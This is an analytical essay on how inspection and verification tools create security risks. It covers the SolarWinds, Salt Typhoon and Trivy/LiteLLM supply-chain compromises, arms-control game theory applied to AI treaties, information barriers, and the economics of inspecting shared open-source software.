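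In 2022, Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone ran 49 certificate tests on two open-source proxies and two antivirus products (*On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors*, 2024). All four rejected or warned about self-signed certificates, but three accepted revoked certificates, and the fourth did so with one type of web server. The basic checks may have improved since 2018, though the two studies tested different products. Browsers often skip the revocation check too, so this fault doesn't show that interception weakened security.

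### SolarWinds and the signed update

The US company SolarWinds sells Orion, a product that administrators use to monitor networks and servers. In 2019 hackers broke into the company's network, and the US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers planted a program on the machine that built Orion from its source code. During each build, the program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor and then put the original back, so developers who read the source code would have seen nothing wrong.

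SolarWinds signed the finished updates with its genuine key, so customers' computers accepted them. The signature showed only that the updates came from SolarWinds, not that they matched the source code.

SolarWinds began distributing the infected updates in March 2020. Nobody raised the alarm until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network. SolarWinds told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the updates. The attackers pursued only a small fraction of these customers. In February 2021 the White House said the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

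Because attackers choose whom to pursue, the same tool can make some customers safer and others less safe. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each year of compromising a supplier, and then pursue one customer in a hundred. The average customer's added risk is 0.05%, far below the break-even of 3.2%. A leading AI developer would probably be among the first they pursued, so its added risk would be close to the full 5%. With the other figures unchanged, the tool would raise that developer's chance of a breach from 10% to 11.7%.

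On 13 December 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off, so they also lost the monitoring it provided. A firewall already blocking all outgoing connections would have been a simpler defence. The backdoor had to contact a server on the internet for instructions, and CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that such a firewall would have neutralised it, as the agency had seen on some victims' networks. SolarWinds has since started building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to alter every build in the same way to escape detection.

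### Salt Typhoon and the wiretaps

Since 1994, US law has required telephone companies to design their networks so that investigators with a court order can wiretap calls. In October 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had gained access to the systems the companies use for these wiretaps.

The FBI and CISA confirmed part of this in a joint statement in November. They said the hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies, stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. The agencies did not say whether the hackers had controlled the interception equipment itself. By late December, the White House counted nine affected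 US companies.

Information about wiretaps can be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the intercepted calls, because it may reveal which of the service's agents the FBI suspects. Any inspection system that keeps a record of its targets creates this risk.

US and allied agencies described the group's methods in a joint advisory in August 2025. The hackers had mostly used known flaws in routers and other equipment at the edge of the network, and the agencies had seen no use of previously unknown flaws. On some routers, the hackers turned on built-in traffic-copying functions, which engineers normally use to diagnose faults. None of these official accounts explains how the hackers got from the routers to the wiretap information.

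The agencies' main advice, issued in December 2024, was to patch equipment, watch for unexplained changes to its settings and manage it over a physically separate network. Officials also urged people at risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the telephone company cannot read. This protects messages from hackers in the company's network, but it also defeats lawful wiretaps there. In January 2025 the US communications regulator ruled that the 1994 law obliges companies to secure their networks against unlawful interception, but it withdrew the ruling that November.

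### From a vulnerability scanner to an AI package

Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security. Many developers run it automatically whenever they build software, to look for known vulnerabilities. The build system often also holds the passwords and keys needed to publish the software.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build system in late February 2026 and stole an access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but this took a few days, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. During that time, the attackers could have used an old token that still worked to steal the new credentials. The entry rates the incident's severity at 9.4 out of 10.

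On 19 March the attackers published an infected version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, a service where developers store and build code. Projects that called the add-on by one of those labels ran the attackers' code at their next scan, even though nobody had changed the projects. The code collected passwords and keys and sent them out, and then the real scan ran and printed its usual results. The infected version was available for a little over three hours and the infected add-on for about twelve. On 22 March the attackers published two more infected versions.

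The European Commission received an infected version of Trivy through its normal software updates, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. On 19 March the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's cloud accounts. They then searched for more secrets with TruffleHog, another security scanner. The first alerts came five days after the attackers obtained the key. The attackers took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to up to 71 clients of the Commission's web hosting service, and an extortion group published the data on 28 March.

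The stolen credentials also gave the attackers a way into other widely used software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to JavaScript packages, then to Checkmarx's KICS scanner, and on 24 March to LiteLLM. Developers use LiteLLM to connect their programs to many AI models through a single interface.

LiteLLM's developers had been running Trivy on their builds. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company, give three reasons why the attack worked in *Security Townhall Updates*. Every step of the build shared one environment, so Trivy could reach secrets meant for other steps. Those secrets included keys for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, which stayed valid for a long time. The build also did not specify a fixed version of Trivy. The attackers used the stolen keys to publish two infected versions of LiteLLM, which collected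 passwords and keys from the computers that installed them.

PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, reports in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the compromised packages were downloaded more than 119,000 times in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them. (Dholakia and Jaff say the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure comes with a timeline from its own service.) The downloads averaged about 780 a minute, compared with a usual rate of about 1,700, and PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations automatically fetched the newest version. The number of victims was probably well below 119,000, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

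One victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. It confirmed a major breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*) and said it was one of thousands of firms affected (The Record, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations (The Next Web, 2026, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*). Within about a month, a flaw in one scanner's build system had put the training methods of leading AI developers at risk, without the attackers having to break into any of those developers.

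Aqua's commercial version of Trivy was unaffected. Aqua builds it on separate systems and adds open-source changes only after a delay and a security review. According to a LiteLLM statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, were also unaffected because the image uses fixed versions of its components. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) records that the company released a clean version on 30 March from a rebuilt system with isolated environments.

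### What would have stopped each attack

PyPI recommends that developers wait a few days before accepting a new version of a package, and that they list the exact hash of each package they use so that a substituted file fails the check. A three-day wait would have avoided the infected versions of both Trivy and LiteLLM, but not the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for about nine months. Waiting also delays security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to scan for vulnerabilities as well and let urgent fixes through. That scanning can itself expose them to attack if the scanner is compromised, as Trivy was.

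Isolation would have been more reliable against the infected scanner. A vulnerability scanner needs the code and a list of known flaws, which the operator can download beforehand. It doesn't need the keys for publishing software or an internet connection while it runs. In a sealed environment without secrets, the infected Trivy would have had little to steal and no way to send it out. The same reasoning applies to Orion, although a monitoring product has to reach many more systems inside the network.

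A link that physically carries data in only one direction is a stricter form of isolation. A monitor that receives data over such a link cannot send commands back to the system it watches, even if attackers completely control the monitor. But the link does not protect data the monitor has already received, so the operator also has to control what leaves the monitor.

Inspecting a read-only copy of the traffic would have prevented the damage from HTTPS interception. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) proposes that computers give a monitor the keys to selected connections so that it can decrypt a copy of the traffic. The browser keeps its own connection to the website and checks the certificate itself, so a badly written monitor cannot weaken the connection or the check. The monitor can detect malware but cannot block it before it arrives.

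However, copying traffic for inspection does not keep it secret. A wiretap is already a read-only copy, and Salt Typhoon wanted to read the traffic. Protecting against this kind of attack requires limiting what the inspection system can read.

Simpler devices would have helped in every case, because they give an attacker less code to exploit and an inspector less to examine. Waked and colleagues note that most of the interception products they tested were ordinary Linux or Windows machines with specialised software added.

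Independent cross-checks catch a tool that gives false results. SolarWinds' separate builds are one such check, since the infected product would have differed from a clean build of the same code. But comparing results with a second scanner would not have exposed the infected Trivy, because its scan results were genuine.

| Case | Most useful defence | Defence that would have failed |
|---|---|---|
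| HTTPS interception | Inspecting a copy while the browser keeps its own connection | Blocking the product's internet access, which it needs |
| SolarWinds | Blocking Orion's internet access; comparing independent builds | Checking the update's signature |
| Salt Typhoon | Separate management network; end-to-end encryption | Read-only copying |
| Trivy and LiteLLM | Scanning without secrets or internet access; fixed versions | Comparing results with a second scanner |

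### When the verifier may be the attacker

In all four cases, the operator wanted the tool to work properly, and an outsider abused it. A treaty between rival states raises a harder problem, because the operator has to let in equipment that its rival relies on.

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with equipment that both sides distrust. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the two checks such equipment needs. The host country must check that the equipment is safe and does not store or transmit secrets, and the inspector must check that the host hasn't tampered with it. These checks conflict, because the host's examination is also its best opportunity to tamper. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty whose term ended in February 2026, inspectors sent copies of their equipment 30 days ahead, and the host could spend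 eight hours partly dismantling the set to be used. The treaty limited the risk by allowing only simple neutron counters.

Vavrek and colleagues propose a test that inspectors can use to detect tampering with a radiation detector. Before handing over the detector, the inspector runs it with a secret series of random settings and records the output. After getting it back, the inspector repeats the series and compares the results, allowing for random variation in the radiation. In one laboratory attack, hidden software duplicated 10% of the recorded gamma rays, but only during the expected inspection period. A country could have used this to remove a tenth of the nuclear material from a warhead and still pass the inspection. The attack altered a software library, so a hash of the measurement program would not have revealed it. The proposed test detected this attack and a second one.

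The test is less useful to the host, because a detector that secretly transmits data could still produce normal measurements, just as the infected Trivy produced normal scans. A host that fears theft has to control everything the equipment sends out.

The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose for AI data centres meet this requirement, because the operator checks and relays everything the verifier's device sends. Even attackers who fully controlled the device would have no channel for stolen data, provided that the operator's guards and shielding rule out radio and other hidden routes. Hackers who broke into the verifier's own offices would find hashes instead of customers' conversations.

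The auditing facility is harder to protect because its computers have to run complicated software on unencrypted data. Using separate suppliers for those computers makes a false verdict less likely but a data leak more likely. Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each year of taking over each of the facility's three sets of computers, independently of the others. They would need all three to produce a false verdict, which has a chance of about one in 125,000, but only one to read the data, which has a chance of 5.9%. The facility therefore depends on its isolation to keep the data secret and on the independence of its computers to keep the verdicts honest. It may occupy only a few server racks, which makes strict isolation more practical there than across a whole data centre.

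A deliberately failed check can give the verifier more than one bit of information. If the verifier has programmed its computers to spoil one of 3,000 checks, the choice of check conveys between 11 and 12 bits, because 3,000 lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹². Ten such failures could reveal a substantial part of an encryption key. The two sides could reduce the leak by reporting only the total number of failures over a long period, but investigators would then need another way to find out what had failed.

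Some of the new risks exist even if the verifier is honest. A thief might want the operator's stored record of its traffic, which could hold a year of customers' conversations. Encrypting the record and storing the keys elsewhere would reduce this risk. The taps could also interrupt service, because the part that rewrites packet headers sits in the path of the traffic. A fault or a deliberate shutdown there would cut the data centre off from its customers.

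A treaty would probably put the same tap design in every declared data centre, because one design is cheaper to develop and examine. That would recreate the shared-supplier problem across a whole country's AI industry. Using two unrelated designs, each at half the sites, would halve the number of data centres that a single flaw could stop, but both governments would have to examine two designs.

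## When inspection reveals secrets to a rival

Inspection can expose a state's secrets even when the equipment works properly and nobody has broken into it. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also sees its layout, guards and other weapons, all of which would help a rival plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security tradeoff and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement has to reveal enough of one side's arming to reassure the other without making that side too easy to defeat.

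### Two states and an open door

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states bargain repeatedly over a disputed good. State B can try to arm, and state A wants to prevent it. Each round, A either offers B a share or ends the bargaining with a costly action, such as going to war or building up its own arms. B opens or closes itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. The investment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success becomes public at once, because B gains by advertising its new power.

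If the attempt fails, A still finds out about it with probability *τ*. This probability is higher when B is open, because A then has inspections or reports in addition to its own spies and satellites. The model leaves out false alarms, but Coe and Vaynman note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain.

Openness can also improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's, but never the reverse. In the earlier inspection game, the inspector only had to decide whether to look. Here it may also want to use what it has seen, so either side can break the agreement.

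Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or responds with conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that B stays closed to deny A the advantage that openness would bring, not to hide its arming, which A expects anyway.

### What a deal requires

A deal without inspections is possible only if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

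Here *δ* is the value of the next round relative to this one, *S* is what the two sides together save by making a deal, and *G* is how much better off B would be armed than caught and punished. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from one secret attempt to arm. The left-hand side is the most that B can expect to lose by trying. A can offer B at most *S* as a reward for complying, and B loses that reward if the attempt succeeds or A detects it. A's own intelligence therefore has to be good enough, given how tempting it is for B to cheat.

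A deal with inspections has to meet a similar condition, with the higher *τ* that openness brings. It also has to meet a second condition, because at any time B could shut the inspectors out and arm openly, or A could attack using what it has learned. The deal must be worth at least as much to each side as breaking it in this way, so these two options together cannot be worth more than the whole disputed good.

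Suppose the good is worth 10 points a round and *δ* is 0.9, so all future rounds together are worth 100. Each attempt to arm uses up 1 of B's points and succeeds one time in nine. A conflict is worth 40 points to B if B is unarmed and 85 if B is armed. A conflict is worth 40 points to A if B is closed and unarmed. Without a deal, B keeps trying to arm, and A tolerates this because fighting would be worse. A can then expect 55 points and B 40, and B's attempts to arm use up the other 5.

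A secret attempt gains B 0.1 × 45 − 1 = 3.5 points on average. The saving from a deal is 5 points, so deterring the attempt requires

(0.1 + 0.8*τ*) × 5 ≥ 3.5,

which means that A must detect at least 75% of failed attempts. The limit on exposure comes from B's other option. Shutting out the inspectors and arming openly is worth about 44 points to B, so a deal can leave A at most 56. If A could get more than that by attacking an exposed B, it would attack.

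| Arrangement | Attempts detected | Value of conflict to A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 25% | 40 | No deal: B would cheat |
| Inspections of declared sites | 50% | 48 | No deal: B would cheat |
| Inspections of any site | 80% | 62 | No deal: A would exploit what it saw |
| Inspections of any site, with other secrets shielded | 80% | 50 | Deal |

If only the first three arrangements are available, the unverified equilibrium persists. B keeps arming without inspection, although both sides would prefer to share the 5 points they are wasting.

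Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This result assumes that enough access can bring detection as close to certainty as necessary, which is doubtful for AI because there may be undeclared data centres. In a version of the model where both states can arm, a severe tradeoff on either side is enough to prevent a deal.

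The severity of the tradeoff depends largely on what else inspectors would see. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are large and few, but a state could assemble the weapon at any of its many military bases. A ban on assembly therefore needs more intrusive inspections, in more sensitive places, than a ban on production.

### Iraq, warships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to check that it was giving up its weapons of mass destruction. Investigators later found that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing the inspectors, and senior US officials concluded that it was hiding weapons.

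Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors to protect himself. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. His palaces were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

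That pattern isn't conclusive, because a government with weapons to hide would also have blocked access to the same office. Captured recordings of Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime are better evidence. Koblentz found no evidence for the usual explanation, that Iraq wanted Iran to believe it still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the tradeoff there would have been no war in 2003. This is much less certain, because a US government already trying to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied with disarmament.

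Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, and the Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

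British ministers worried particularly that France might lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. This fits the model only loosely, because France was a partner and not a likely attacker. American fears that Japan would learn about the defences of the Philippines fit much better. Coe and Vaynman found little support in the records for a rival explanation, that states wanted to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. Governments discussed the distinction but could not agree which weapons were offensive.

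In 1964, the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles on both sides, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and some American officials privately disliked inspections too. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that military missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart, because the missiles had moved into silos while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. On either account, detection had become easier without inspectors, as the model requires. But the freeze would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer missiles than the United States, which was reason enough to refuse it even without inspections.

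The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 included inspections. The United States first demanded access to any site at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same access to its own weapons plants. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring at the gates of one missile factory on each side and inspections of other listed sites. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals were mainly hiding disorganisation. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame".

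A simpler explanation also fits the INF case: a new leader wanted an agreement and overruled his army. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic arguments about verification arise from the tradeoff between transparency and security, since a government with nothing to fear from inspectors could grant whatever access the other side's hawks demanded. But politicians still decide how much exposure they can tolerate, and the model does not explain why they change their minds.

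Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that arms control agreements, of which she counts about 225 since 1713, become more likely when political upheaval makes a rival's intentions harder to read. A state that had expected its rival to cheat now sees some chance of cooperation, but takes the risk only with intensive monitoring. A state that had relied on informal restraint becomes less sure of it and wants a written agreement, usually with light monitoring. By this argument, doubts about the other side's new politics helped produce the INF Treaty.

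### Telling military from civilian uses

Three sets of cases, chosen by the researchers who proposed the theory, are a limited test of it. Vaynman and Volpe examine a broader set of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. For each, they ask how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. The first determines how closely inspectors have to look, and the second determines how many other secrets they are likely to see.

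| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: several agreements | Warships: agreements that relied on each side's own intelligence |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: repeated talks, no agreement |

Anti-satellite weapons can pose both problems at once. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. The United States said the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of space systems could reveal too much about American military and civilian technology.

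Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone. Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology has a treaty limiting its military use, and that treaty has no verification system. The pattern supports the theory, although the sample is small and Vaynman and Volpe classified the technologies themselves.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and access to that code could reveal the workings of many other systems. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of what they possess, but concede that any response would then come only after the damage was done.

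### Chip locations and military computing

Verification of AI may not require access to the code. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concentrates on chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. But even a count can be sensitive. A verifier wants to confirm that every chip is where its owner says it is, while armed forces that depend on those chips do not want a rival to know which sites to attack.

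Harack and colleagues point out that the tradeoff disappears if a rival's intelligence services already know everything an inspection might accidentally reveal. A huge commercial data centre is visible from space, so declaring its location gives little away. States have also disclosed more sensitive sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states have agreed to declare their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

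A small military data centre in a bunker is a harder case. For such sites, Harack and colleagues propose special hardware that would let the verifier monitor chips closely without learning exactly where they are. The verifier could not then use the location signals proposed for exported chips. It would also depend more on tamper-resistant hardware, because inspectors could not visit the site.

They think states could verify rules on computing in data centres with about five years of serious effort, even if militaries used some of that computing. But they expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. Knowing how a drone recognises its targets would help an enemy deceive it.

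### When the race itself is dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) agree that a treaty covering all AI would probably fail, but are more hopeful about one that covers only superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. They expect a superintelligence project to need the largest data centres, which would make it easy to distinguish. A state could also keep those data centres separate from its military computing, so that inspectors would see little else. They accept that control would be harder if developers could spread training over many small sites, which Harack and colleagues assume will be possible.

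Katzke and Futerman also argue that the danger of a race makes an imperfect tradeoff acceptable. A race could lead to war, to loss of control over the AI, or to a dangerous concentration of power in the winning state. They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a state racing alone gets 2 and one holding back alone gets 0, although their table reverses these two figures.

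Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the state should hold back if *p* is above one ninth. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the threshold would rise to one half. Verification therefore has to provide less assurance when a race is much worse than mutual restraint.

The example from Coe and Vaynman's model gives a similar result. If the dangers of a race reduced A's payoff by another 5 points, a deal would save 10 points instead of 5, and the required detection rate would fall from 75% to about 31%. Inspections of declared sites would then be enough. A decisive weapon also makes cheating more tempting, but if being armed were worth 90 points to B instead of 85, the required rate would rise only to about 38%.

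Katzke and Futerman's argument works only if leaders on both sides take the danger of superintelligence seriously. A government that is confident it could control a superintelligence might prefer winning alone to mutual restraint. It would then be in a prisoner's dilemma and would cheat whenever it expected not to be caught.

### Showing only what the agreement requires

The INF Treaty is a precedent for the last row of the earlier table, where shielding makes a deal possible. One Soviet factory made the SS-25 missile, which the treaty allowed, and had also made the banned SS-20. The two looked alike from outside and had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers devised an X-ray sensor that could check the size of the second stage without anyone opening the missile's canister.

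Engineers call this approach an information barrier. The device measures something secret but shows the inspector only what the agreement requires. The strictest designs for checking nuclear warheads show nothing but a green or red light. The INF sensor showed images, and the Soviet side later complained that the images covered several centimetres more than the treaty allowed.

The less a device displays, the harder it is for the inspector to notice that the host has altered it. The before-and-after test by Vavrek and colleagues does not help if the host refuses to return a device that has measured a secret. Random selection offers some protection. Suppose the inspector leaves ten identical devices with the host to examine, then picks one at random to use and four more to dismantle. The host does best by altering two, which gives it only an 11% chance that the inspector uses an altered device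 and dismantles only unaltered ones. The host can also pick some devices to dismantle and check for hidden transmitters. Both checks assume that dismantling a device reveals any change, which is doubtful for modern chips.

States can also disclose information in stages. In 1959 the Soviet Union told the United Nations that it feared admitting inspectors while it still faced threatening rivals, and proposed that inspections become more intrusive as disarmament progressed. Cryptographic escrow is a modern version of this. A state hands over a hash commitment for each entry in a full list of its sites, then reveals the entries a few at a time as trust grows. If satellites find a suspicious building, the state has to reveal a matching entry or admit that it left the building out.

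Each entry needs a long random number added before hashing, because locations are easy to guess. A processor computing a billion hashes a second could try every square metre of the world's land in under two days. Escrow also cannot show that the list is complete, and an omission is discovered only if someone finds the missing site.

Computing is easier than warheads to verify without revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues note that a method revealing only compliance might involve no tradeoff between verification and secrecy, and zero-knowledge proofs come close to such a method. But a verifier still needs intelligence or wide access to the country to rule out secret data centres, and states find wide access hardest to grant.

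### Trusting a third party

Two rivals could also let a neutral body see everything and report only whether each is complying. The IAEA comes closest, and its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry, but West Germany accepted inspections anyway. Vaynman and Volpe explain that nuclear plants reveal little about a country's armed forces, and that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

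The agency's older system for detecting violations concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon under it. Baker finds no known major failure under the stronger system that followed.

The IAEA's record on confidentiality is hard to judge, because successful spying may never become public. Iran has repeatedly accused the agency of leaking information to its enemies, including the names of nuclear scientists, and the agency has denied it. In May 2025 the agency reported evidence that Iran had collected highly confidential IAEA documents, which suggests that the agency has not always kept its secrets.

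The nuclear deal that Iran signed in 2015 allowed close monitoring of its reactors and enrichment plants. Coe and Vaynman note that it left out the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, and they defend the omission on the grounds that access could have helped the United States choose targets. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that Iran had declared to the IAEA, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. No public evidence shows that inspection data guided the bombing, but a government deciding whether to admit inspectors will remember that the attackers hit places inspectors had visited.

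Iraq's experience was worse. The CIA infiltrated the UN commission there, which was separate from the IAEA and drew its inspectors from governments that included Iraq's enemies. An AI agency would have to recruit from the few countries with the necessary experts, which are also the main rivals. A nuclear inspector who spies can take away measurements and plans, but an AI inspector with access to a data centre's storage might be able to copy the model itself.

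## Who checks software that everyone shares

Anyone can inspect open-source software because the code is public, but nobody is required to. AI developers share a great deal of this code. Many train models with PyTorch, connect to them through packages such as LiteLLM and run everything on Linux, and each package depends on others. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (Schmid, Gaspar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that installing an average package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript, means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

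A user who finds malicious code can report it, and the registry can remove it for everyone. All users benefit from the inspection, but the inspector has to do the work. Schmid and colleagues conclude that developers with hundreds or thousands of indirect dependencies end up approving updates blindly.

Developers look instead for signs that somebody else has checked. *Cargo Sherlock* (Hassnain, Basu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones: many downloads, a known author, or an audit by someone they trust. The paper's tool automates this reasoning for packages in the Rust programming language. It gives each assumption a penalty and finds the set with the lowest total penalty that implies a package is safe. In one example, the tool marks a package as safe because it has many downloads. A high download count is good evidence only if some of the people who downloaded the package looked at its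 code rather than relying on the count alone.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose *n* users depend on a package. Each loses *L* if nobody inspects it, and inspecting it costs a user *K*, which is less than *L*. If every user inspects with probability *p*, the chance that none of the other users inspects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. A user who does not inspect therefore loses *L*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ on average, and a user who does inspect loses *K*. Users are willing to mix only when these are equal, so

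1 − *p* = (*K*/*L*)^(1/(*n* − 1)).

The chance that nobody at all inspects is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or

(*K*/*L*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If inspecting costs one tenth of the loss it prevents, this is 0.1^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

| Users | Chance that a given user inspects | Average number of inspectors | Chance that nobody inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.80 | 1% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 2.26 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 2.30 | 9.8% |
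| 1,000 | 0.23% | 2.30 | 9.98% |

Adding users makes the package slightly less safe, because each user relies more on the others. It also wastes money, since a hundred users together lose 10*L* on average, while appointing one of them to inspect would cost 0.1*L*. It is also an equilibrium for one user always to inspect and the rest never to, but nothing in the game determines who that user should be.

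In the volunteer's dilemma, each user's chance of inspecting the software falls as the number of users grows, just fast enough to cancel the benefit of the extra users. The programmer Eric Raymond's well-known claim about open-source software, made in the 1990s, that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" would follow if that chance stayed the same. If each of 1,000 users inspected with the 2.3% probability from the hundred-user case, the chance that nobody looked would be less than one in ten billion.

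Real people fall somewhere in between. In a laboratory test of the game published in 2017, the economists Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer, which the theory does not predict. They attribute the difference to random variation in people's choices. With enough users, a few will inspect the software even when it isn't in their interest.

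The dilemma is worse when attacks are rare. If one release in 1,000 is malicious and would cost each user $1 million, each user loses an average of $1,000 per release. A $5,000 review is therefore not worthwhile for any single user, even one who knows that nobody else will look. In the only equilibrium, nobody inspects, although 100 users together would lose an average of $100,000 per release.

### Total effort, weakest party or best effort

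The economist Hal Varian showed in *System Reliability and Free Riding* that the effect of free riding depends on how individual efforts combine. Security may depend on everyone's total effort, the weakest party's effort, or the best single effort.

How well code review works depends mostly on the reviewers' total effort, because they read different parts and notice different things. In Varian's simplest model of this case, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the others rely on it.

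An attacker needs only one maintainer's account, so a package's login security depends on its weakest maintainer. If each of the 39 maintainers behind an average npm package has a 1% chance of losing their credentials in a year, there is a 32% chance that at least one will. One maintainer who halves their own risk reduces the total by only about a third of a percentage point. A registry that requires stronger login protection for every maintainer reduces the risk far more than a few careful maintainers can.

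Malware scanning is closest to the best-effort case. One scanner that recognises a malicious release can protect everyone, so free riding does little harm as long as somebody has enough reason to scan well. The fit isn't perfect, because several scanners with different rules catch more than the best one alone. Datadog, which publishes a free scanner, notes that such tools detect an attack only if their rules cover its signs.

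### Protection that depends on the neighbours

In 2003, Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described a related problem they called interdependent security. In their main example, an airline that screens all its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. An airline gains less from screening its own passengers' bags when more of the danger comes from other airlines.

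Suppose five firms use one another's software. Over some period, an unprotected firm has a 40% chance of a direct breach, which would cost it $10 million, and a 20% chance of passing a breach to any given partner. Protection costs $2.4 million and prevents direct breaches but not those that arrive from partners. A firm can suffer the loss only once. If *m* of the other firms are unprotected, protection is worth

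0.4 × 0.8ᵐ × $10 million.

Protection is worth about $1.6 million to a firm when none of the other four protects itself, so no firm buys it. It is worth $4 million when all four do, so every firm buys it. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the firms can be stuck in the worse one.

Protection by a few firms can lead the rest to adopt it. If one firm protects itself, the others each still face three unprotected partners, and protection is worth only about $2 million to each of them. If two firms do, the other three each face two unprotected partners, and protection is worth about $2.6 million to each, so they adopt it too. A regulator or large customer would therefore have to persuade only two of the five. But if breaches spread almost every time, protection would be nearly worthless to a firm until all its partners had it.

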